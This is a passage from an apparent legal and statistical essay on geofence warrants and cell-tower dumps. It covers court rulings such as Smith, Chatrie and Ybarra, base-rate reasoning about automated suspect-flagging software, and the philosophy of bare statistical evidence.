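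Investigators often use a looser rule than requiring a phone to appear at every scene. In *Perry*, Massachusetts police linked six robberies and a killing, collected seven tower dumps and looked for any number that appeared in at least two. The dumps contained 50,951 different numbers, according to Courthouse News. Seven scenes form 21 pairs, so the looser rule creates many more opportunities for coincidence. With the illustrative figures above, about 1,000 phones would appear at two or more of seven scenes by chance, and 17 at three or more. The looser rule is sensible because a culprit may leave no record at some scenes or may not have committed every crime. The police in *Perry* later decided they could not be sure that one of the robberies was the same man's work.

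Perry's number came up at two scenes, which would be weak evidence on its own. But his phone had been in contact with another phone around the time of the killing, and Gaziano records that the second phone's number came up at three scenes. Two linked phones that both recur are much less likely to be a coincidence than one. Multiplying the two probabilities would overstate how unlikely it is, though, because couples and workmates call each other and travel together.

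The whole calculation has the same weakness, because multiplying 1% by 1% assumes that being at one scene makes a person no more likely to be at the next. But people have routines. If two scenes lie along a commuter road and 20% of the phones at the first regularly pass the second at that hour, the overlap is 1,000 phones instead of 50. If half of those people also pass a third scene, 500 phones appear at all three, a thousand times as many as random draws would give.

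More phones can appear at several scenes by chance even when the scenes don't share a road, because some people, such as delivery drivers, move around more than others. If a tenth of the phones accounted for half the records at every scene, we would expect about 139 phones to appear at two scenes by chance and six at three, instead of 50 and 0.5.

Arnold & Porter reports that investigators in the Mississippi tower-dump applications narrowed their request to six locations over two days and asked only for phones that had connected to two or more towers. The judge agreed that comparing scenes can be uniquely effective. But the areas included major highways that thousands of drivers use daily, and some of the time windows fell in the rush hour. A filter for phones at two or more towers could therefore pick out commuters as easily as gang members.

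Police can reduce the problem by comparing scenes that few people would have an innocent reason to visit all of, such as towns far apart at different times of day. They can also give some matches more weight than others. *Spatio-Temporal Linkage over Location Enhanced Services* (2018) takes this approach to a related task, deciding whether records in two databases belong to the same person. It requires matches at several different places and does not give every match full weight, because many other people's records might match there.

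### An automated flag on a million drivers

A geofence search starts from a known crime and a place where the culprit must have been. Software that scans traffic for signs of trafficking starts with neither, so the base rate (the share of the people it screens who are guilty) can be tiny.

Suppose the software checks 1,000,000 drivers, of whom 100 are traffickers. It flags 90% of the traffickers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

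- It flags 90 of the 100 traffickers.
- It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent drivers.
- Of the 10,089 flagged drivers, 0.9% are traffickers. This is the software's *precision*, or hit rate.

With 90% detection and a 1% error rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a driver is guilty by 90. Those odds were 1 to 9,999 before the flag and are about 1 to 111 after it, so a flagged driver is still probably innocent. People who hear the two rates may assume the opposite because they ignore the base rate.

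Catching more traffickers would barely raise the software's precision, which would reach only 1% even if it caught all 100. To reach 50% while catching 90, it could make no more than 90 false flags, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one innocent driver in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester would need to run the software on about 33,000 drivers known to be innocent without getting one false flag.

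A system's detection rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its alerts. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argues that the accuracy claims for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts police, cover how often it misses a gunshot but not how often it sends an alert when nobody fired. The brief is advocacy, but the distinction is right, because a system could detect nearly every gunshot even if most of its alerts came from other sounds, such as fireworks.

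Police could require a second flag before acting. If another system had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 traffickers and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent drivers, so about 45% of the drivers flagged twice would be traffickers. But two systems that react to long night drives on the same highway will tend to flag the same innocent people, much as one commuter turns up in several tower dumps.

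## The view that no search may begin with everyone nearby

Some judges and civil-liberties lawyers would stop a reverse search before anyone estimates how likely each phone is to belong to the culprit. They argue that police need a reason to suspect a person before looking through that person's private records, and that having been near a crime is not such a reason. They consider a warrant that names nobody and covers a crowd of mostly innocent people to be a general warrant, however many crimes it might solve. EFF, a digital-rights group, thinks people should be able to go out with a phone without fearing that a digital dragnet will make them suspects. In August 2024, the Fifth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt the argument.

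### Smith and the 592 million accounts

On 5 February 2018, a man attacked a postal driver behind a rural post office in Mississippi and took mailbags containing $60,706. A camera across the road recorded two vehicles and the attacker, who held a hand to his ear for several minutes as if on a phone. Nine months later, postal inspectors still had no suspects. They had learned about geofence warrants by then and obtained one for the area around the post office from 5 to 6 p.m. on the day of the attack.

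Google's list had only three phones. One belonged to Jamarr Smith and another to Gilbert McThunel, and the inspectors decided that the remaining one was irrelevant. Smith's phone records and Facebook friends led them to a third man, and a jury convicted all three men. Two of the three phones on the list therefore belonged to robbers, compared with one of 19 in Chatrie.

In *United States v. Smith*, King (2024) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that the warrant was a general warrant and therefore unconstitutional. Courts sometimes let police search everyone at a scene, but only with reason to think that everyone there is involved in the crime. The inspectors had no such reason. They could describe only a place and an hour in which the person they wanted might turn up. To find out who had been there, Google had to check all 592 million accounts that used Location History.

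The government pointed out that it had asked for data about one crime at one place and time. King replied that the search was broad even if its results were narrow, and that narrow results can't make a general warrant valid afterwards.

On probable cause, King borrowed an example from the law professor Stephen Henderson. A prosecutor may be very sure that some customer of a bank is committing tax fraud. If certainty about the group were enough, she could read every customer's records, and a bigger bank would strengthen her case. Henderson finds this absurd and concludes that police need probable cause for each person whose records they obtain. In the notation used for the Virginia phones, he would look at *c* ÷ *k*, the average chance for each phone, rather than *c*. His example is less damaging to geofences than King suggests, because the prosecutor is looking for a crime she assumes exists,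 whereas the inspectors had a robbery and knew where the robber had stood.

The 592 million accounts are the most striking part of the opinion and the easiest to challenge, since no inspector saw the records that Google rejected. King answered that Google was acting under government orders, so its search was the government's. That establishes whose search it was, but not whether a rejected record counts as searched. *Chatrie* may have made this part of *Smith* harder to defend, because only Gorsuch said the search began as early as Google's first look at the records.

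According to Lawfare, the court treated Google's database as a single "place" too big to search. Police rely on large databases for many other purposes, and Mondaq's *The Impact and Future of the Fifth Circuit's New Hard Line Stance* warned that a broad reading of the decision could extend to many other common searches.

King also drew repeatedly on *Against Geofences*, a 2022 Stanford Law Review article by Haley Amster and Brett Diehl. They argued, as Kagan later did, that even a brief snapshot of someone's location can be revealing. They also found police using geofence warrants to investigate stolen pickup trucks and smashed car windows. The point about snapshots is a strong reason to call a geofence a search but a weaker reason to ban geofences, since police with a warrant may search a bedroom, which is at least as private. A legislature that objected to using geofences for smashed car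 windows could limit them to violent crime.

The convictions stood under the good-faith exception because the technique was new and the inspectors had consulted federal prosecutors before using it. Judge James Ho, who agreed with the ruling, acknowledged that the robbers would probably have got away with the robbery without the geofence, but wrote that "hamstringing the government is the whole point of our Constitution."

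### From Google to the phone carriers

In February 2025 the FBI asked Andrew Harris, a magistrate judge in the Southern District of Mississippi, to authorize tower dumps from four carriers. Agents were investigating killings, shootings and vehicle thefts. They suspected a violent street gang and could name seven of its members. They wanted records for nine places, covering between ten minutes and an hour at each. Harris refused in *In re Four Applications for Search Warrants* (2025).

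The government argued that *Smith* was different because Google had needed to check every account in its database. Harris replied in a footnote that the invasion of privacy in *Smith* had not depended on how widely Google searched. He was right about King's finding that a search had occurred, which she based on how revealing location data is. But she relied heavily on the 592 million accounts in calling the warrant a general one, and a carrier answering a tower-dump warrant does not need to check all its customers.

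Harris therefore had to rely on the other part of King's argument, that police must have cause for each person. He supported it with *Ybarra v. Illinois*, a 1979 case in which officers with a warrant for a bar and its bartender also searched a customer. The Supreme Court held that being near a suspect does not by itself justify searching someone. Harris accepted that the carriers' records might well include the culprits. But he thought the FBI wanted "access to an entire haystack because it may contain a needle", when it could neither describe the culprits' records nor justify examining everyone else's.

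The tower dumps also covered a much larger area than the geofence in *Smith*. A tower's range was at least a mile, so it covered more than 80 times the area of the geofence King described. Churches, medical clinics, a courthouse and an airport lay within a mile of the nine places. Harris thought the dumps could expose thousands of people.

Harris also objected that agents would decide which phones looked suspicious only after going through the lists, and that an innocent person might have been at more than one of the scenes. *In Re: Warrant Applications for Four Tower Dumps*, a brief by Tome, de Gruy and colleagues for defence lawyers and civil-liberties groups, added that the government would keep the data and might use it in unrelated investigations. The FBI had promised not to use innocent people's data in investigations without a court order, and to dispose of it after the last appeal.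 A judge could meet these fair complaints by fixing the selection rule in advance and ordering earlier deletion, so they don't justify refusing every tower dump. To refuse them all, Harris needed the argument that police must have a reason to suspect each person.

### A possible exception for repeat offenders

Two months later, Judge Miranda Du of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada followed Harris in the Spurlock murder case, where the tower dump had listed 1,686 phones. She agreed with the defence that the warrant was like letting police search the bags of everyone near a theft. A bag search is more intrusive, because officers have to stop people and see everything they are carrying, but the comparison better describes how little police knew about each person. The county judge who signed the warrant had expected relatively little data from a remote road, so even a careful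 judge can badly underestimate how many people a tower dump will expose.

At the hearing, Spurlock's lawyer conceded that a tower dump could be valid if police were investigating a series of robberies and had evidence that the robber carried a phone each time. Police could then look for the phone that had been at every scene. Du noted the possibility in a footnote but did not rule on it, since the Nevada case involved killings at one place.

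The concession matters because comparing several scenes usually exposes more bystanders than searching one, as when police collected 150,000 numbers to find the two High Country Bandits. Anyone who accepts that search can't object to the Mono County warrant simply because it took innocent people's data. They would have to object instead that the police had no way of describing the killer's phone.

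In June 2025 the government returned to Harris with narrower applications, limited to phones that had connected to two or more towers. He refused again, as Court Watch's *DOJ Denied Yet Again* reports. He wrote that the government would still obtain everyone's data and would have to search it to decide which phones to discard.

### Judge Reeves's ruling and the government's appeal

The government asked District Judge Carlton Reeves to overturn the refusals. On 5 August 2026 he upheld them and declared tower dumps "per se unconstitutional", which means no application, however narrow, could justify one.

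Reeves relied on *Chatrie*, then five weeks old, but it supports only part of his conclusion. Court Watch said the Supreme Court had struck down geofence searches, but the Court did not go that far. According to Arnold & Porter, Reeves read *Carpenter*, *Smith* and *Chatrie* together as "a trail of breadcrumbs". He took from *Chatrie* the point that obtaining location data is a search however short the period, which mattered because the June applications asked for as little as ten minutes at each place.

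The government also compared tower dumps to security cameras. Reeves answered that cameras record people in public, while a tower dump can identify people inside buildings and other sensitive places. He rejected the argument that cell-site data is too imprecise to need protection.

Reeves relied on *Smith* for the rest. The applications identified no particular user and gave no reason to suspect the owner of each phone. The two-tower filter did not help, because "[p]ost facto narrowing cannot justify an unparticularized search." He reasoned that carriers would have to search every record in their possession to find phones that appeared twice. That is doubtful if he meant every customer's records, since a carrier can go straight to the records of the towers concerned. If he meant only the records from those towers, he was right that a carrier must check them all, but the same is true of finding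 an entry in any list.

A judge outside the Fifth Circuit could therefore accept everything in *Chatrie* and still approve a tower dump. Even before *Chatrie*, some courts had found that a tower dump was a search without banning it. *'Cell tower dump' required a warrant, federal judge rules* (Berkman, 2026) describes a case about the armed robbery of a cash courier in Swansea, Massachusetts, in which the judge found a search but upheld the warrants as particular enough. Perkins Coie's *New Jersey Appellate Court Sets Constitutional Limits on Tower Dump Warrants* reports a decision requiring a particularised warrant, which suggests that some tower dumps could meet that requirement. Reeves acknowledged that the Eighth Circuit had accepted a similar showing of probable cause in 2021.

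The Justice Department appealed in September. On 30 November 2026, the day its brief was due, it asked the Fifth Circuit to dismiss the appeal, saying only that it "has determined not to proceed", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ abruptly waves white flag on mass spying tool* (2026). The 1 December report mentions no order granting the request, but such requests are usually a formality. In *State of Texas v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2025), for instance, the Fifth Circuit clerk's office dismissed a federal appeal on the government's motion.

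A dismissal would leave Reeves's refusal in place without making it a precedent. The appeals court would not have considered whether he was right, and other judges, even in his own district, could still disagree with him. Because Reeves also found these particular applications defective, they could treat his statement about all tower dumps as *dictum*, a remark that does not bind because the judge did not need it to decide the case. The government has not explained its decision, but dropping the appeal removes the risk that the Fifth Circuit would extend *Smith* to tower dumps in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

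### Guest lists, cameras and DNA databases

Police have long used other methods that begin with a group of mostly innocent people. Comparing these methods with phone searches helps show which part of the objection matters most.

| Search | Whose records someone checks | What police learn about innocent people | Whether police can describe the culprit's record beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence in *Smith* | All 592 million accounts | Where those inside the area were | No |
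| Tower dump at one scene | Phones on the nearby towers | Roughly where they were, and often whom they contacted | No |
| Tower dumps at several scenes | Phones on the towers at each scene | The same, usually for more people | Partly, as a phone that recurs |
| Hotel guest list | Everyone staying there | Their names and the dates of their stay | No |
| Shop's security camera | Everyone in view | What they did in a public place | Often, if the footage shows the crime |
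| DNA database | Every stored profile | Usually nothing, unless a profile matches | Yes |

Detectives who ask a hotel for its guest list after a murder have no reason to suspect most of the guests, yet few people call the request a general warrant. The usual legal answer is that the register is the hotel's own business record, so police are not searching the guests. That answer depends on the kind of data, not on how many innocent people are on the list. It is also a little uncomfortable, because a by-the-hour motel is among the revealing places in a list that King quotes from Amster and Diehl.

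Reeves's answer about cameras depends on the data too. It works for one shop's recording but would be less convincing for a city-wide network that stored months of footage, since police could use that footage to reconstruct where people had been, much as they do with phone records.

A DNA search is the hardest case for anyone who objects to scanning itself. Software compares a trace from the crime scene with every profile in the database, though nearly all of those people had nothing to do with the crime. But police start with a precise description of the person they want, and they normally learn nothing about people who don't match. Because police have that description, Harris could approve of the search without contradicting himself. King's complaint about checking 592 million accounts would be much harder to reconcile with such a search.

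The number of innocent people can't be the whole objection either. In *Smith*, police received the data of only one person they then dismissed as irrelevant, and the court still found a general warrant. In Spurlock's case, they received the records of well over a thousand. If each person has a right not to be searched without cause, both searches violated the same right, though the Nevada search was worse because it affected more people.

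The most consistent version of the view, then, is that police may not obtain someone's protected data without a reason to suspect that person. Even this version has trouble with ordinary searches. A warrant for a drug dealer's phone also gives police his sister's messages, though nobody has shown probable cause against her. Defenders can reply that suspicion of the dealer limits the search, because police see only the people who were in contact with him. A tower dump has no suspect to limit it. The reply is plausible, but it turns the rule into one about how a search begins, and it permits a good deal of intrusion on innocent people once the search has begun properly.

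### A rule for software that looks for suspects

Applied to AI, the view implies that officials may not scan a whole population to generate suspects. The comparison with Henderson's bank fits such software better than it fits a geofence. A program that screens every customer for signs of tax fraud starts without a known offence, and its operators can be confident of finding something only because they look at so many people. Similarly, police who screened the million drivers in the earlier example could be almost certain that the data included traffickers, although only one driver in 10,000 was a trafficker.

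Better software would not make such a scan acceptable under this rule. Two of the three phones in *Smith* belonged to robbers, and the warrant was still invalid. A program that was right two times in three would fail for the same reason if its operators had to search everyone's protected data to produce the flags. Supporters would see that as the point of having a right. But officials would have to give up even a very accurate system, including for crimes they have few other ways to detect.

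The rule also needs to distinguish looking for a suspect police can already describe from using a search to produce one. If the rule forbade every automated check of the whole population, police could not compare passing number plates with a list of stolen cars. Harris's version would allow that comparison, because officers can describe the car before the camera records it. It would not allow a program to search everyone's journeys for an "unusual" pattern, because police would have no particular driver or vehicle in mind when they switched it on.

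## The view that a narrow warrant, approved step by step, is enough

Orin Kerr, the law professor who supported the government in *Chatrie*, rejects the Fifth Circuit's view that every geofence warrant is a general warrant. His brief, summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *My Amicus Brief in the Geofence Warrant Case, United States v. Chatrie* (2026), argues that when the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant, it must be possible to write a lawful one. On this view, police may collect data about people they have no reason to suspect, as long as a judge has confined the request to a small area and a short time. Several people who could accept this first step think a judge should also have to approve following anyone in the data further or learning their names.

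### How a warrant can be particular without naming anyone

At the Supreme Court hearing, transcribed in Rev's *Geofence Warrant Hearing*, Justice Sotomayor pointed out that the Midlothian warrant, unlike a historical general warrant, identified a crime, a place and a limited period. She thought it looked more like the warrants the Court had discussed in its cases on tracking beepers.

In one of those cases, United States v. Karo (1984), agents had a beeper hidden in a can of ether to learn where the can went. The government objected that it could not describe the place to be searched, because that was what agents wanted to learn. The Court answered that agents could describe the object carrying the beeper, why they wanted to track it and for how long. In a geofence case, police know the place but not the person. In both situations, the warrant lacks the detail police are trying to find, and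 tight limits on everything else can make up for it.

Kerr had suggested that the U.S. Supreme Court concentrate on the warrant, where he thought the justices might agree and the factual record was fuller. The majority did the reverse, but it said that particularity usually depends on how much ground and time a search covers, and that judges must consider the technology involved. It supported this by citing the pages of Kerr's brief that defend narrow geofence warrants. The citation is not an endorsement, but it suggests that the majority did not think all such warrants were void.

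Kerr thinks the first step of the Midlothian warrant was narrow enough. The Albuquerque warrant that Google complained about covered about 28 times as much area. Unlike the Fifth Circuit's rule, his test can distinguish the two, but it gives no figure for how large an area is too large. It also measures area and duration, when the real concern is the number of people inside.

### One house or a block of flats

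The harder question is what police need probable cause to believe. The government argued that they needed only probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help solve the crime. Kerr (2022), in *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants*, defended a similar position after the district court ruled that police needed probable cause for each user. He gave the example of a house shared by four people. Police who have good reason to think there is evidence somewhere in the house can get a warrant to search all of it, including the bedrooms of people who had nothing to do with the crime, without suspecting any of the four.

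The Supreme Court went further in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978). Police had searched a student newspaper's office for photographs of demonstrators who had attacked officers, though they suspected nobody at the paper. The Court said the critical element was reason to believe that the things police wanted were on the property, and the *Chatrie* majority quoted that test when it explained probable cause.

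Opponents rely on *Ybarra*, in which officers with a warrant for a bar searched one of its customers. Kerr answers that the case set a special rule for searching someone's body. He is right that *Ybarra* does not settle the matter, because looking up a record on Google's computers is different from going through a customer's pockets. But opponents have a better comparison. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian-leaning public interest law firm that supported Chatrie, quotes Judge Berner of the Fourth Circuit, who wrote that police can't search every unit in an apartment building just because some unknown part of it holds evidence; they need cause for each unit.

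Much therefore depends on whether Google's database is one place, like a house, or many, like a block of flats. Chatrie's lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, told the justices that it was organised by account, like a row of safe-deposit boxes. The majority's reasons for finding a search support his argument. If each user's Location History is a private journal, as Kagan suggested, it is hard to treat the whole collection as a single place belonging to Google. The government has an easier argument for a carrier's cell-site records, because a list of connections to one tower looks more like a single business record.

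Even if the government wins this argument, a judge who signs the warrant has found only that the company probably holds a useful record, and has made no finding about any person whose record comes back. If Google were certain to have recorded the Midlothian robber, police would have ample cause to obtain the list, but each of the 19 users would still be almost 95% likely to be innocent. Similarly, police who lawfully find the murder weapon in a shared house still have to work out whose it is.

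Probable cause of this kind also does little to limit the size of a search, as Henderson's example of the bank showed, so nearly all the limits have to come from particularity. That may be tolerable for the first list, where a judge can check the area and time period covered. In Midlothian, however, the warrant dropped the geographic limit at the second step.

### Jackson's objection to the later steps

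Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, at least in its second and third steps, which the rest of the majority would not say. She did not say whether the first list was lawful.

Her first complaint was that the warrant set no criteria for narrowing the list. At step two, officers could obtain another hour of location data, this time with no geographical limit. The warrant required only that they "attempt to narrow down the list," so they did not have to narrow it at all. The same wording governed step three, when officers could obtain usernames, dates of birth, account numbers, email addresses and telephone numbers.

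Jackson also objected that no judge saw the results between steps, so officers could get more sensitive information without persuading a magistrate that this particular information would probably yield evidence. She thought this arrangement gave officers a "roving commission", a phrase she took from a 1967 decision striking down New York's eavesdropping law.

The police's conduct supports her. They sought unrestricted data on all 19 users, and only Google's insistence stopped them from getting it. Jackson thought even the nine users they settled on may have been too many, because three of their devices showed trips to and from sensitive places and no judge had decided whether there was cause for that intrusion.

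The Institute for Justice makes a similar case in more detail. When the magistrate signed the warrant, the evidence about phones was that the robber had held one and seemed to be speaking on it. Nobody could have known then which users police would want to follow, so the magistrate had no facts about them to judge. The officer later chose the users himself. The Institute argues that this would be unconstitutional even if he chose correctly, because the Constitution gives the decision to a judge. It says police should have gone back to a judge with evidence about specific accounts after the first list, and again before asking for names.

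The Institute compares the warrant to one in Lo-Ji Sales v. New York (1979), which named two films at an adult bookshop and left officials to decide on the spot what else was obscene. That warrant grew from two pages when the judge signed it to 16 by the end of the search. The Supreme Court held that officials could not fill in a warrant as they went along. The comparison fits Midlothian well, because the detective and Google negotiated which names went on the list, which Unikowsky said cast Google "into the role of magistrate."

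The Institute goes too far in arguing that police chose whom to identify at step three only because those people had been near the credit union. By then police also had two hours of their movements. The problem is that police asked for Chatrie's name without first going to a judge, who might well have found the timing of his movements enough to justify the request.

Kerr's doubts about step two are more surprising, given which side he was on. He wrote that it was unclear whether the Fourth Amendment allows multi-stage warrants and that the particularity of the second step was debatable. He added that Chatrie may not have raised these points in time, in which case the courts could treat them as waived. If one warrant can't cover several stages, the obvious alternative is a separate warrant for each.

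A magistrate could also approve step two in advance for any phone that arrived within 15 minutes before the robbery and left within five minutes after it. This would be analogous to the warrants the Supreme Court approved in United States v. Grubbs (2006), a case that Kerr cites, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as the delivery of a parcel of contraband. Police would not need to return to the judge, who would already have decided which phones qualify. Advance approval meets Jackson's complaint about criteria, though perhaps not her complaint about supervision. It would not satisfy the Institute, which wants evidence about specific accounts.

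### Limits that judges have set

Judges were experimenting with such limits well before *Chatrie*. In 2020 Sunil Harjani, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, approved a geofence warrant for a series of suspected arsons. The warrant covered short periods in the early hours of the morning. Investigators had drawn the areas around the fires and the nearby roads, leaving out homes and businesses along them. They had not named a suspect, and Harjani based his approval on how they had drawn the boundaries.

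A colleague in the same district, Gabriel Fuentes, refused an application that year in an investigation into stolen medicines. The government had removed the step in which Google would supply names, but conceded that it could still get them with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's finding of probable cause. Fuentes was not persuaded that this protected anyone, and the same objection applies to any safeguard that police can bypass.

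In December 2021, G. Michael Harvey, a magistrate judge in Washington, D.C., approved a warrant close to what Jackson wanted. It covered about three hours in total, split into windows of two to 27 minutes. Google would first produce an anonymous list of devices. To learn who owned any of them, investigators had to return to the court and identify those devices, and the court, rather than the police or Google, would decide whether to order disclosure. The process omitted the second step that caused so much trouble in Midlothian.

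The highest court in Massachusetts took a similar approach to tower dumps in Commonwealth v. Perry in 2022. It held that the dumps were searches but refused to ban them. It upheld one of the two warrants and suppressed the evidence from the other, because that application had not given enough reason to think the records would contain evidence of the crimes. For future cases, the court required that a judge issue the warrant and that police include a plan for permanently disposing of irrelevant data once the prosecution ended. The federal judge in the Swansea courier case later took the same approach.

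The most practical set of limits comes from Canada. In R. v. Rogers Communications (2016), police near Toronto investigating jewellery-shop robberies had obtained orders for tower records that would have exposed more than 40,000 customers, including their billing details. Justice John Sproat of the Ontario Superior Court found the orders far too broad and set out guidelines for future applications. Police should:

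- show that they understand the need to proceed in increments and intrude as little as possible, and have tailored the request accordingly
- explain why every tower, date and time is relevant
- explain why they need each type of record
- give any details that would let the company run a narrower search
- ask for a report based on specified data, in place of the data itself
- justify any request for the underlying data
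- confirm that they can meaningfully review the amount they are asking for.

The guideline about reports could greatly change tower dumps. If police are looking for a phone that was near several robberies, the carrier can compare its records and hand over only the numbers that recur. If one carrier had held all the numbers in the High Country Bandits case, or the carriers had a safe way to compare lists, the FBI would have received two numbers and never seen the other 149,998. Under the *Chatrie* majority's reasoning, most of the people with those other numbers might not have been searched at all, though they might have been under Gorsuch's test.

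These rulings guide other courts but don't bind most of them, and more decisions should follow. The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court vacated geofence rulings by the Eleventh Circuit and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals and told both courts to reconsider, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). Some would prefer that legislatures rather than judges settle the details. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Chatrie v. United States* (2026) urged the Court to avoid an all-or-nothing answer and to encourage legislation with proper guardrails.

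### What a second visit to the judge would add

A judge brings no new evidence about who committed the crime, but the time another application takes is a weak objection to requiring one, at least for past records. The Virginia police applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery, so another day or two would hardly have mattered. In an emergency, police may not need a warrant.

Step-by-step approval helps because an officer has to write down reasons before seeing the next batch of data. A judge could have asked the Midlothian detective why he wanted to follow two phones that had left before the robbery began. He may have thought they belonged to lookouts, or he may have had no good reason.

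This has limits. The magistrate who approved the original warrant either did not notice or did not mind that it set no criteria. Police had also obtained the thousands of warrants that Google challenged, and they mostly did not answer its objections. They may have solved the crime another way or lost interest, but their silence suggests that a signature on a warrant did not guarantee care. A company also may not step in next time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* notes that police may continue to seek geofence data from firms other than Google, some of which may be less willing to object.

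A judge would also need some way to tell a good narrowing rule from a bad one. The rule "arrived shortly before the robbery and left straight after it" might fit half the people who use a cash machine, even though it sounds selective. *Navigating the Terrain of Geofence Warrants* (2024), a law journal note, proposes a two-step warrant with clearly defined standards for probable cause and particularity. Definitions would help, but a magistrate couldn't learn from them how often innocent people's phones fit the rule.

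One way to find out would be to have the company apply the same rule to the same place on ordinary afternoons and report only how many phones matched. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the robber's phone was recorded and fits the rule. If the rule picks out an average of 0.5 innocent phones in an ordinary hour, a single match in the hour of the robbery has a 33% chance of being the robber's (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)). If the average is 0.05, the chance is 83%. The two rules could look equally sensible to a magistrate who doesn't have the counts. The magistrate can still usefully check that a rule is clear and that officers wrote it before seeing the data, but can't tell how much suspicion a match justifies.

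### Staged approval for automated flags

For AI, this view implies that officials should set their criteria before running the software and get approval from someone outside the agency before each more intrusive step. For example, police investigating a robbery might have a program compare anonymous routes, but they would need a judge's permission to extend the tracking or learn a name.

Fixing the criteria is simple when they are a distance and a time, but a trained model may not have criteria that a judge can read. Officials could still freeze the model version, the data it uses and the score that triggers a flag, so that nobody adjusts them after seeing whom the program picks out. That would prevent some abuses, but it would not give the judge the reasons Jackson was looking for unless the program could also report which facts about a person produced the score.

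Step-by-step approval also becomes difficult when a search flags many people. In the example of screening a million drivers for trafficking, the software flags 10,089. If a judge spent 15 minutes on each request to identify a driver, reviewing one scan would take more than 2,500 hours, over a year of full-time work. The court would instead have to approve the rule for the whole group. It would then be deciding whether to expose about 9,999 innocent drivers to find 90 traffickers, and it could not do so sensibly without knowing those figures.

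The screening program also has no known crime to limit its scope. A judge who took particularity seriously could approve software that helps sort the phones near a robbery and still refuse a standing scan of everyone on the road.

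## The view that suspicion needs a reason about the individual

A judge can approve every stage of a geofence search, and police can obtain a name, without any finding that someone on the list probably committed the crime. Some judges and legal scholars think police need a reason specific to a person before stopping, searching or arresting them. On this view, belonging to a suspicious group is not enough, even if the odds of guilt are fairly high. This objection concerns what police infer from data rather than how they obtained it, so it easily extends to software that flags people.

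### Three men in a car and a dozen people in a bar

The oldest of three leading cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Di Re* (1948). An informer named Reed told an investigator he was going to buy counterfeit petrol-ration coupons from Buttitta in Buffalo, New York. The investigator and a detective found Buttitta at the wheel of a parked car, Reed in the back holding two coupons, and Michael Di Re in the front passenger seat. They took all three into custody. At the police station, officers found 100 counterfeit coupons in an envelope between Di Re's shirt and his underwear.

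The U.S. Supreme Court held that Di Re's conviction could not stand, even though he had the coupons. Before the arrest, officers knew only that he was in the car. The men had met in daylight on a city street, and a passenger who saw papers change hands would not necessarily know that they were ration coupons, let alone forged ones. Reed had identified only Buttitta as guilty. The Court also refused to justify the search by what it found.

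The bar case that Judge Harris cited against tower dumps was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant because the bartender had told an informant that he would have heroin for sale that day. Officers patted down every customer, between nine and 13 people. One of them, Ventura Ybarra, had heroin in a cigarette pack. The Court ruled six to three that the search was unlawful, because "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" does not by itself give police probable cause to search someone. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought officers could reasonably assume that anyone at the bar might be involved, since they expected to find the heroin there.

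The same argument failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). An officer stopped a car for speeding and found $763 in the glove compartment and five small bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the three men inside would say whose the money and drugs were, so he arrested all of them. Joseph Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed. The Court unanimously held that the officer had probable cause to arrest him.

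Di Re and Pringle were each one of three people in a car, so group size doesn't explain these results. The better explanation is that in *Pringle* the police had a theory that covered every passenger. The amount of drugs and cash suggested dealing, and a dealer would be unlikely to bring along an innocent person who could give evidence against him. The U.S. Supreme Court had already said in *Wyoming v. Houghton* (1999) that passengers often share an enterprise with the driver, unlike the "unwitting tavern patron" in *Ybarra*. In *Di Re*, the informer had weakened any such theory about the passengers by accusing only the driver.

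People on a geofence list are usually more like the tavern's customers. Police had no reason to think that the 19 users near the credit union and the church knew one another. The robber's claim to have lookouts might have justified suspicion of two phones that arrived together, but not of everyone in the circle.

*Pringle* also shows how easily a theory about a group can be wrong. Pringle said his companions had known nothing about the cocaine, and the police released them. If he was telling the truth, a sensible generalisation about drug dealers had led an officer to arrest two innocent men.

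### The spectators who did not pay

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the underlying puzzle in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The other 501 climbed the fence. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who came in which way. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. In a civil case they need only show that their claim is more likely than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that he climbed the fence. Yet most people think the organisers should lose. If those odds were enough, they could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, including against the 499 who paid.

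The difficulty remains even when the probability is higher. If 900 people had climbed the fence, each spectator would be 90% likely to have done so, and the organisers could still win against the 100 who had paid. Yet courts will often accept the word of one eyewitness, who may well be less than 90% reliable. The problem with the headcount therefore seems to be something other than low probability. Philosophers call this kind of evidence *bare statistical evidence*, because it gives the make-up of a group and nothing more about the individual.

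Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the missing element is a suitable causal link between the evidence and the fact it is meant to prove. When a witness truthfully reports that a man climbed the fence, his climbing caused her to see it and say so. The headcount has no such connection to him, and it would support the same claim against the person in the next seat.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, which they called *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. If the man had paid, the witness probably would not have said that she saw him on the fence. But the headcount would have been 899 gatecrashers instead of 900, and the case against him would have been just as strong. Enoch and his colleagues thought courts should value sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake.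 Someone who will lose the lawsuit whether or not he pays has less reason to pay.

### What a phone record is evidence of

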